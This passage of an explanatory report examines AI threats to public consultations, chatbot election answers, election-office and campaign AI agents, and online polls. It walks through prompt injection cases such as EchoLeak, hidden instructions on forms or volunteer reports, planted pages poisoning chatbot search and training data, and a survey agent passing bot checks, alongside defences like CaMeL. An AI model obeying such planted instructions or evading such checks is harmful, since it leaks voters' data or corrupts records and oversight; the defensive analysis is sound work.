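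Recording whether reviewers added or removed a theme in each disagreement would help only a little. An attacker who wanted to hide concerns about air pollution would make Consult omit that theme, but the tool's ordinary errors, as reviewers judge them, are mostly omissions too. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times, and the Scottish reviewers also added themes more than twice as often as they removed them. Officials would therefore need to know how often the tool normally omits a theme and look for a rise above that rate. Detecting a small rise takes a far larger sample.

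In practice, an audit of themes can reliably detect large distortions but not small ones. Suppose the tool normally omits a theme by mistake from 6 percent of responses, and an attacker removes it from a further 1 percent. Reviewers would need to check about 6,600 responses, instead of 299, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the attack with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the attacker removed the theme from a further 10 percent rather than 1 percent, about 100 responses would be enough. These error rates are invented, and officials would rarely know the normal rate for a new theme so exactly, which would make a small attack even harder to detect.

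Small distortions do less harm in a consultation than in an election, because the most common theme doesn't automatically win. Departments, like small discussion groups, can also count tick-box answers with ordinary software, which keeps the most important numbers away from the AI. The language model then processes only the reasons people gave. But tick-box answers are the easiest to fake in bulk, as the vaping consultation showed.

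A second language model from a different company could sort the same responses as a further check. This would be cheap, since the water analysis cost £240 to run. The two models' results would often differ even without tampering, but if one ranked air pollution second and the other ranked it sixth, officials would know which comments to read. A second model would not make the system software-independent, because the same hostile comment might mislead both.

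### Checking whether the authors are real

An audit of how the AI sorted comments can't detect fake ones. If 20,000 comments submitted under stolen names all complain about the cost of new furnaces, a perfect audit will only confirm that they belong under "cost".

Requiring proof of identity would stop many fakes, but it would also exclude genuine respondents. Some have no suitable documents, and others, such as a water company employee reporting pollution, need to stay anonymous. In the vaping consultation, 248 respondents were aged 13 to 17, the age group the policy was largely about. Collecting identity documents from thousands of people would also create a new store of sensitive data that attackers could steal.

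Lighter barriers have similar but smaller drawbacks. Limiting responses from one internet address would have hindered the vaping bots, but people in a library or a shared house often use the same address. Maani and Gilmore accept that such limits, and puzzles that screen out bots, make automated campaigns harder to run but don't remove the incentive. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that each barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part".

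Contacting a random sample of commenters excludes nobody, and it gives useful results even when many don't reply, as long as the agency publishes how many it contacted. Suppose an agency writes to 400 of 20,000 commenters, 100 reply, and 60 say they never commented. Even if the 300 who didn't reply were all genuine, 15 percent of the sample would be false, which suggests at least roughly 3,000 false comments in total. The South Coast agency can't make such an estimate from five replies to a small, apparently informal sample.

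A department could go further and email every commenter a copy of the comment, with a link to report it if they didn't send it. This would cost very little and would expose the use of stolen names fairly quickly, provided the fake comments carried the real people's email addresses. An attacker could still get around it by setting up thousands of new mailboxes, but this takes more effort and may leave patterns that investigators can find. The email could also list the themes the tool assigned, so that commenters could check the sorting. Most people wouldn't check, but those with the most to lose from a wrong label probably would.

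The vaping consultation also required respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government published a summary of their views but disregarded them when deciding its policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. The consultation asked no similar question about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest. Such questions work on companies that care about their reputation, but whoever sent the 90,835 fake responses would presumably have answered them falsely.

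### Counting comments or weighing them

Many of these problems would matter less if officials considered only the arguments in comments, not the number of comments. If 20,000 comments making the same point counted no more than one, there would be little reason to forge the other 19,999. The FCC took roughly this position in 2017, when it said it had relied on the substance of the comments and not their number. Even without fakes, the total is a poor measure of public opinion because people choose whether to respond. A properly sampled opinion poll is better, although AI can contaminate polls too.

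Elected decision-makers may find this difficult. Members of the South Coast board would have known about the 20,000 emails whatever the official procedure said. Numbers can also be informative: if thousands of real people describe the same difficulty in claiming a benefit, that is evidence of how common the difficulty is. Fake comments can do harm even when nobody counts them, because a language model can invent a moving personal story or a false statistic as easily as it can repeat a slogan. Officials who weigh arguments would have to check the factual claims their decision depends on.

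Ignoring the numbers also makes altered sorting more dangerous. If officials rely on arguments instead, an attacker may need to hide only one good argument, which sampling fails to catch. Changing the totals would require altering many responses, and a modest sample would probably reveal that. DSIT acknowledges the related legal concern that someone must still properly read and consider all the responses when a department uses AI.

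A department can read every response to a small consultation. The Incubator for AI found that officials who used its software on 800 responses about digital inclusion identified the themes faster, but still had to read every response to write their report. With 50,000 responses, officials could use software to group near-identical comments, then read one from each group and every comment that fitted no group. This would greatly reduce the reading if most responses came from template campaigns. It would help much less if an attacker had used a language model to word each fake comment differently, because officials would have to read thousands of fakes to find the few original arguments among them.

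## Web pages planted to change what chatbots tell voters

A chatbot that searches the web can draw on anything anyone has published, which matters more as voters turn to chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. The article suggested that the 2026 midterms might be the first US elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers.

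The best-known suspected source of material planted for chatbots is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Auditors have found chatbots citing its pages and repeating claims it had spread, but their estimates of how often this happens vary widely. None of the audits measured whether the answers misled voters.

### The Pravda network

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb,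 an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read them, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech shows that one maker of pro-Russian propaganda had this goal, but he is not known to run the network, though it has spread some of his stories. A tiny audience could also mean that the operation isn't very good. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025),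 in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Training data and live search

A planted page can affect a chatbot's answers through the model's training data. The developer copies billions of web pages, filters them and trains the model on the rest. If many of these pages contain the same false claim about a politician, the model becomes more likely to repeat it when someone asks about that politician. The attacker may have to wait many months for the developer to collect new data, then train and release a model. The answer may contain no link, so outsiders usually can't tell which pages influenced it. Planted training text could also install a backdoor, but the audits of the Pravda network covered only ordinary answers.

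Planted pages can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through live web search than through training. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query and bases its answer on passages from the results, often with links that an auditor can follow. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. The chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching, because two weeks is too short to train and release a new model.

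Planted claims can also reach chatbots indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and chatbots also find it when they search. A chatbot could therefore repeat a claim from the network while linking only to Wikipedia.

### What the audits found

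NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. It asked about the claim neutrally, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 percent repeated the claim, 48.2 percent debunked it and 18.2 percent did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it included a caveat urging caution.

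Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those answers debunked it, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Many of these could have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the Russian outlets that the network copies, or accepted a false premise in the question. The 33.6 percent is therefore the rate at which chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, and the share of answers the network changed could be much smaller.

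Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network, and most of the links came from Microsoft's Copilot.

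In *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked more broadly at sources attributed to the Russian state. Four chatbots answered questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine, and 18 percent of the 300 answers cited at least one such source. Only two links led to the Pravda network. ISD counted citations rather than false answers, so its figure isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33.6 percent.

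A 2026 study by Demos, a British think tank, tested how chatbots respond to claims from another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. Demos analysed about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6 percent of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. InternetUA reports that Demos called planting material for chatbots to find "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot answers from retrieved text.

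| Audit | Prompts | Answers | Main result | Pravda network links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in neutral, leading and malicious forms | 450 | 33.6% repeated the claim | In 56 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported a false claim | In 34 answers |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions, from neutral to malicious, in five languages | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source | Two links |
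| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, in three languages | About 3,000 | 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate | Tested a different outlet |

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, rather than the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, also said that the test used its raw model rather than its finished product. These objections are fair, and the study is weak evidence about the chatbots most voters use now. But other organisations build their own chatbots on small, cheap models like these, so their behaviour still matters.

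### How the prompts change the result

ISD's test shows the effect of question wording most clearly because it used the same chatbots and topics throughout. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased questions and 24 percent of answers to malicious ones.

NewsGuard did not publish a similar breakdown, but it gave some figures to the German broadcaster DW. DW's *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts in around 16 percent of cases. If that means 16 percent of the 300 answers to those prompts, about 48 of them were false. The other 103 false answers were then among the 150 answers to malicious prompts, a rate of 69 percent. If it means 16 percent of all 450 answers, the rate for malicious prompts was about 53 percent. Either way, most of the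 false answers came from malicious prompts, which were written to produce them.

A small change in a question's wording may affect how chatbots answer. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had blocked Donald Trump's social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answers to that question that linked to the Pravda network. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because NewsGuard's report debunking the claim had been online for weeks when they asked, and the chatbots could find it.

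The neutral and leading prompts are the most informative about the risk to voters. Someone who has just heard a rumour may well ask why a candidate did something, without asking whether the candidate did it. The malicious prompts mostly measure how easily someone can use a chatbot to write propaganda, which is a different danger.

Chatbots may also have improved. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that in May 2025 they repeated the network's claims or did not respond 24 percent of the time. The figure in the earlier audit was 51.8 percent, though the two tests may not have used the same claims.

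### Scarce coverage or deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda links they found to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Their three questions on widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, never produced a link to the network. All 34 links came from questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected answers on all kinds of topics.

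This is good evidence that the network has not changed chatbots' answers in general, although it is based on only three questions. It is weaker evidence that deliberate planting doesn't work, because a newly invented story has no reliable coverage at first. The person who invents the story creates the data void and can fill it immediately. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it.

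Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could target data voids deliberately, but they doubt that the Pravda network does. It copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not mainstream media cover the topic, whereas they would expect a targeted campaign to concentrate on obscure subjects. They are probably right about how the network works, but a network that copies everything will still fill many data voids, and voters will get the same answers as if it had filled them deliberately.

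Local elections may be more exposed to planted pages than the war in Ukraine is, because many local questions get very little coverage. If a polling place moves, perhaps only a county website and one local newspaper will mention it. An attacker might then need only a few convincing pages, rather than millions, to mislead a chatbot about it.

### From a false answer to a misled voter

This year's midterms produced a case outside the auditors' tests. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. She argues that chatbots can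 give an influence operation more credibility than any social media post.

In the Talarico case, a planted falsehood got into AI answers while people were voting. Whoever made the video may not have been targeting chatbots, since a video can also persuade people directly. To show that the answers misled voters, researchers would need to know how many people asked about Talarico, what the chatbots told them and whether they believed it. The AI companies have much of this information. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would help more than more test prompts would.

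### Errors that nobody planted

Chatbots also give inaccurate voting information when no one has attacked them. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers rated about half of the answers from an earlier generation of models as inaccurate. For example, Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, and nothing suggests that anyone planted that claim.

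Accuracy has improved greatly since then. States United's *AI and Elections* reports errors in 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. The testers found no factual errors in a second round in January and February 2026, but omissions were still common. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about races for governor.

A chatbot that leaves out a candidate may have made an ordinary omission or been attacked. To tell which, investigators need the pages the chatbot retrieved. They can then rerun the question with and without a suspicious page, as a court could do with a suspicious passage in a petition. They would still have to find out why someone published the page, because an outdated county web page can have the same effect as a planted one.

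### A chatbot limited to the voter guide

A voter-information service can avoid planted web pages by not searching the web. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot designed to answer only from California's official voter guide. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three November ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half used the chatbot to answer quiz questions, and the others used a digital version of the guide.

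On questions whose answers lay deeper in the guide, the chatbot reduced the error rate from 24.3 to 10.6 percent and saved about seven seconds per question. Its users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. On basic questions, it didn't improve accuracy and slowed people slightly.

These benefits were gone about a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without access to either source. The chatbot also had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, though the estimates for voting were imprecise. About a third of the messages to the chatbot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in, so the experiment mostly shows that BallotBot is good at looking things up.

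The experiment compared BallotBot with the guide, not with a chatbot that searches the web, and nobody attacked BallotBot during it. BallotBot's design protects it against planted pages, but not completely, because its OpenAI model could still add something from its training.

A similar service used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election reference site. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. The service's users reported a closer match between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose than did people who used their preferred source of election information. This benefit also suggests that such a service can influence votes, which would make it a more attractive target. According to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, researchers are still testing how CivicChats,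 a newer chatbot about ballot measures, affects voters.

### What each safeguard protects against

Developers can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that one model's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. Blocking fails when the same text appears on a site that isn't blocked. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that other sites publish the same claims. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that blocking RT's own site would not have stopped because an Azerbaijani site had reposted it.

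A list of approved sources is stricter, because it excludes a new site until someone has checked it. But it can exclude useful information, such as a local newspaper's report that a burst pipe has closed a polling place.

Provenance checks trace a passage past the site where the chatbot found it to its original source. If 40 sites carry translations of one RT article, the software should treat them as a single source and tell the user that the source is RT. This would protect against reposting and false impressions of agreement, but it can't show whether a claim is true. Hershkovitz recommends that public bodies using AI also decide how much confidence their data deserves and what to do when they lose that confidence.

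Refusing to answer is most useful in a data void, where the only pages available may be bad ones. BallotBot replied that the information was not available in 746 of 6,805 exchanges (11 percent). A refusal helps voters much more if it includes a link to the election office. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2 percent of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6 percent of its other answers. In February 2026, Google began replacing many of its written election answers with lists of links. This prevents the AI from stating a falsehood in its own words, but voters still have to judge which links to trust.

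Election offices can also ask popular chatbots a fixed set of questions every day and check the answers. They should ask each question many times, because the answers vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, about 17 percent of the time Gemini's answers differed on whether to support the false claim. If a planted page affects one answer in ten, asking 29 times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the false answer at least once.

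These tests detect a problem but don't prevent it, and they cover only the questions on the list. A list written in September would not have included the accusation against Talarico, so staff would have to add new rumours as they appeared. They could also publish a correction quickly, which would give chatbots a reliable page to find.

### Whoever edits the official source

Limiting a chatbot to one official source makes that source much more valuable to an attacker. The Pravda network published millions of articles but appeared in a small share of answers, whereas someone who could secretly edit the text BallotBot draws on might change every answer about a ballot measure with one sentence.

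California's secretary of state compiles the state's voter guide and the attorney general prepares the summaries, but supporters and opponents of each measure submit their own arguments. A campaign could word its argument, in plain view, so that a chatbot would be likely to repeat it. Each passage should therefore keep a label showing who wrote it, so that the chatbot doesn't present a campaign's claim as the state's impartial analysis.

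Officials have always been able to slant a voter guide, but a chatbot makes this harder to notice. A reader of the guide can see the opposing arguments, but BallotBot's answers averaged only 96 words and may leave them out. Voters have some protection because the state mails them the printed guide, which they can compare with the chatbot's answers. The chatbot's operator could also store an approved copy of the guide and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would expose later edits to the guide, but not slanted wording that officials had approved or a change to the chatbot's instructions.

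Polling places are harder to protect this way because officials may have legitimate reasons to change them up to election day. The office needs a second person to approve each change to a polling place and a record of who made it. It should also alert the staff responsible for that polling place, who would know whether it had moved.

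## AI assistants in election offices and campaigns

Chatbots that answer voters' questions usually can't open an election office's own records, but election offices and campaigns also use AI assistants that can search staff mailboxes and files. Some vendors now sell agents that process paperwork. These assistants and agents read text from strangers while they have access to private data. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that shows what an attacker can do with that combination.

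### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and other office software, and answers questions using the emails and files its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose some of that material by sending the user one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began with an email containing instructions worded like an ordinary business request. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the recipient, it could follow the instructions and put private information into its reply. The recipient's own software then sent the information to the attacker while displaying the reply, without the recipient having to click anything.

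Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, so customers had nothing to install. The company reported no known attacks on customers. Users would probably not have noticed an attack, so the reliability of that report depends mainly on how well Microsoft could detect one.

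*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which the victim still had to click a link. A later flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed it in mid-2025. The private data left from OpenAI's servers, so an organisation checking its own computers and network might have found no trace of the theft.

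### What an outsider could get

EchoLeak was an attack on confidentiality, but it had the same cause as the attacks on integrity in courts and consultations. In each case, text from a stranger reached a model that could do things the stranger couldn't. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), written with a laboratory at Arizona State University and the consultancy The Elections Group, uses this Copilot flaw to warn election offices about their own AI tools.

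An election office holds dates of birth, driving licence numbers and sometimes the addresses of people hiding from a violent partner. An attacker could later use some of these details to change voters' registrations, because many states let a person do this online by entering a licence number and a date of birth. A campaign holds donors' contact details, private polls and advertising plans. In 2016, Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign by tricking him into giving up his password. An attacker exploiting a flaw like EchoLeak could steal emails without a password.

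### AI in voter registration

Most AI products that read registration forms or check eligibility use older kinds of machine learning, according to CivAI, but some vendors offer agents that make decisions as they process paperwork. Datagrid, one such vendor, proposes agents that would look for duplicate voters across counties and write the notices officials send to those voters. This is a sales pitch and doesn't show that any county uses the product that way. *Algorithmic Elections*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that officials are beginning to use AI to remove people from voter rolls and verify postal ballots.

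Election offices have good reasons to want help. Votebeat's *Texas’ backlogged voter applications highlight how difficult it is to register* (2026) reported that an error at a Texas state agency left a backlog of at least 200,000 voter applications in September 2026, weeks before the midterms. An official with a backlog that large would be tempted to use an AI agent.

The *AI Prompt Library* from Arizona State University's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory includes a design for reading voter registration forms. Software extracts the text, and a language model then sorts the state, party and name suffix into fixed categories. The model may return only a listed category or a blank, so an instruction hidden in the form can't make it write a command. A hidden instruction could still make the model return the wrong party, which in some states would keep a voter out of their party's primary. The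 laboratory suggests combining the AI with manual input, which would give someone a chance to catch the error.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission is more cautious, advising offices never to put individual voter registration information into AI and not to begin their use of AI with mission-critical processes. An office that followed this advice would not use AI to read voter registration forms.

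A wrong or missing entry on a form can stop someone from voting. Votebeat (2024) found that about 24,000 people in Arizona had their registrations on hold in July 2024 because of problems with their forms. Joe Biden won the state by about 10,500 votes in 2020. An attacker who could create errors on that scale might change a close result, even though the people on hold would not all have voted, or voted the same way.

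### One form and three levels of access

Suppose a county uses an AI agent to process scanned voter registration forms. A mailed form reports that a voter has moved, and someone has added an instruction in small print on an attached sheet, telling any AI that reads it to change the addresses of other voters on the same street. The damage depends on what the county lets the agent do.

| Access | What the agent can do | Worst outcome |
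|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up records and show a clerk how the form differs | It misleads the clerk about the form, or leaks the voter roll if it has any way to send data out |
| Propose-only | Also put changes in a queue for a clerk to approve | The clerk approves false changes without noticing |
| Write | Change records itself | It moves or cancels thousands of voters, and nobody finds out until they try to vote |

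An agent with read-only access can still leak data. In EchoLeak, Copilot could not send emails by itself, but the attacker found another way to get the data out. The county should block the agent from contacting outside servers, including by loading images or links in its replies. It should also let the agent open only the record that matches the form, so that a leak would expose one voter instead of 400,000.

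Propose-only access depends on the clerk checking proposals carefully, but a clerk with a long queue may check them as quickly as reviewers checked Consult's labels. The approval screen should show the scanned form next to the old and new entries, because a clerk who saw only the agent's explanation could be approving the attacker's wording. The software should also accept no more than one proposed change per form, so that an agent that followed the small print could not fill the queue with changes to the neighbours' records.

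If an attacker used an AI assistant with write access to delete names from the voter roll, the county would probably find out from voters. In most US states, people whose names are missing from the roll can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count if they later confirm that the person was eligible. This works for a few voters, but thousands of provisional ballots would cause long queues, and some people would leave without voting. The county could restore the old records from a backup if it discovered the changes in time.

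Comparing the number of forms scanned with the number of records changed each night would reveal the crudest attacks. If the office scanned 300 forms and the agent changed 9,000 records, software without AI could flag the mismatch. The comparison would miss an agent that made one false change for each form, but a letter to the voter's old address would often expose the false change.

David C advises that a tool handling strangers' emails should have no more power than a stranger. Anyone can mail in a form asking the county to change one record, so the agent should only be able to propose one change to that record. An attacker who fooled it would then gain little more than someone who forged an ordinary form, and election offices already have procedures for forgeries.

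### Restricting an agent after it reads outside text

A fixed set of permissions can be too strict for some tasks. The county's agent may need to search the whole roll for duplicates in the morning, when it handles only the county's own data, and process the post in the afternoon. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that labels each piece of data with who may see it and which sources influenced it. The system restricts which tools an agent can use after the agent has read untrusted data. Under this system, the county's agent would lose access to the rest of the roll once it opened a posted form.

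*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using such labels along with least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. It also describes two difficulties. A model mixes text from many sources, so it is hard to tell which parts of its output were influenced by an untrusted source. Strict labels can also block legitimate work, such as following instructions in an outside manual. A person can approve those exceptions, but people who get too many requests will start approving them out of habit, so researchers are also trying to reduce how often agents need approval.

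Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses the mixing problem by using two models and fixing the plan before either model reads any outside material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. The first model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program listing the steps. The second model reads the untrusted outside material and extracts what the program needs, but it can't use any tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check the values against security rules before each action.

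A clerk in the county might ask the agent to compare a form with the voter's record and propose any change of address. The first model would write a program that gets the licence number from the form, finds the matching record, extracts the new address and puts one proposal in the queue. The second model would then read the form, including the small print. The small print might garble the address, but it couldn't make the agent change the neighbours' records because the program has no step for that.

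CaMeL can't verify that an address is true. An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, an attack Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the program proposes cancelling a registration when a form reports the voter's death, a false report will trigger that proposal. The design would also give little protection to a court that only wants a summary, because the second model writes the summary and may slant it.

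### Security gained and usefulness lost

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, in which some of the material contains hostile instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two other systems that restrict what an agent can do.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
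| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt the other two systems to the test, so it may somewhat favour SecureClaw. Zero successes in 629 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5 percent for attacks of this kind (1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.005).

An assistant that completes fewer than a third of its ordinary tasks is hardly usable. It could even make an office less secure. CivAI warns that employees may use their own unsecured tools if the office doesn't provide a good one. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it writes a whole program where an ordinary agent would choose its next tool.

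Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on multi-step professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to write instructions for handling data it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to give it a full description of each tool's output format. Registration forms should suit this design better than email does, because every form has the same fields.

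The same team found a weakness when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their example, one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction. A second agent included a summary of that information in its request to a third, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything in the request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. An election office could create the same problem by having one agent read forms and pass notes to another that edits records.

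Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents separately. Without CaMeL, 12.9 percent of the attacks in their simulations succeeded on average. CaMeL on each agent reduced this to 0.2 percent, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by only a further 3.2 percentage points. One recent model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this may only reflect the attacks they used, since tougher tests have found weaknesses in every leading model.

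How well a defence performs in testing depends a great deal on the attacks used. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that another AI rewrote after each failure. On one small model, a filter that had stopped all the standard attacks let 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, a system by some of the *AutoDojo* researchers, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points.

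Their study also suggests that users can reduce the risk without new software by making more precise requests. With no defence, 87.5 percent of standard attacks on that small model succeeded when the user let the documents determine what the agent did, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. The rates were 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two kinds of more precise request. A clerk should therefore ask the agent to compare the address on a form with the voter's record, rather than to "deal with today's post".

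*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), another successor, could matter to counties with old registration software, which agents often have to operate through the screen, as a person would. It adapts the design by having the first model write a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agent can then react to what it finds, but only in ways the plan allows. More branches also give an attacker more opportunities for branch steering.

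For now, a county would get most of the protection it needs by limiting an AI assistant to one record at a time and letting it only propose changes. CaMeL becomes more valuable when an agent must combine several tools, and an office is more likely to buy it as part of a product than to build it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL doesn't need access to a model's internals, so a vendor could add it to a commercial model.

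### Campaign assistants

Campaigns give AI more freedom than election offices do, and some political consultants already use agents. Campaigns also have to open messages from strangers, because some come from volunteers, donors and journalists.

CivAI describes no confirmed attack on a campaign's own AI tool, and neither does the Canadian cybersecurity agency in its advice to democratic institutions. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because neither organization set out to collect cases and a campaign that discovered such an attack just before an election would have little reason to announce it.

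An attack on integrity could be simple. Suppose a campaign's AI agent reads volunteers' reports and updates the list of streets that still need a visit. An opponent signs up as a volunteer and sends a report containing an instruction to mark the candidate's strongest neighbourhoods as finished. The agent follows the instruction, and canvassers spend the last weekend before the election elsewhere. The campaign might attribute low turnout to the weather, and even if it later found the message, it couldn't make up the lost canvassing.

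Comparing the list with canvassers' own records of where they went would expose this quickly. The agent should also be restricted to updating the streets assigned to the volunteer who sent the report. That would limit the harm from a false report to roughly what a dishonest volunteer could already do.

### AI answers in opinion polls

An attacker can also mislead a campaign by feeding false answers into its polls, without tampering with its tools. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. Its answers were coherent and plausible enough to pass a broad set of checks for poor-quality or non-human responses. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

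A few false answers can make a close poll show the wrong candidate ahead. If 520 of 1,000 genuine respondents support a candidate and 480 support the opponent, adding 41 fake respondents who all choose the opponent will put the opponent ahead, 521 to 520, even though the fakes make up just under 4 percent of the sample. Pollsters also give extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, such as young men, so fakes claiming to belong to those groups would count for more.

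Ordinary sampling error can also reverse a lead that small, but sampling errors tend to cancel out over several polls, whereas an attacker can push every poll in the same direction. Surveying more people wouldn't help if the share of fake responses stayed the same.

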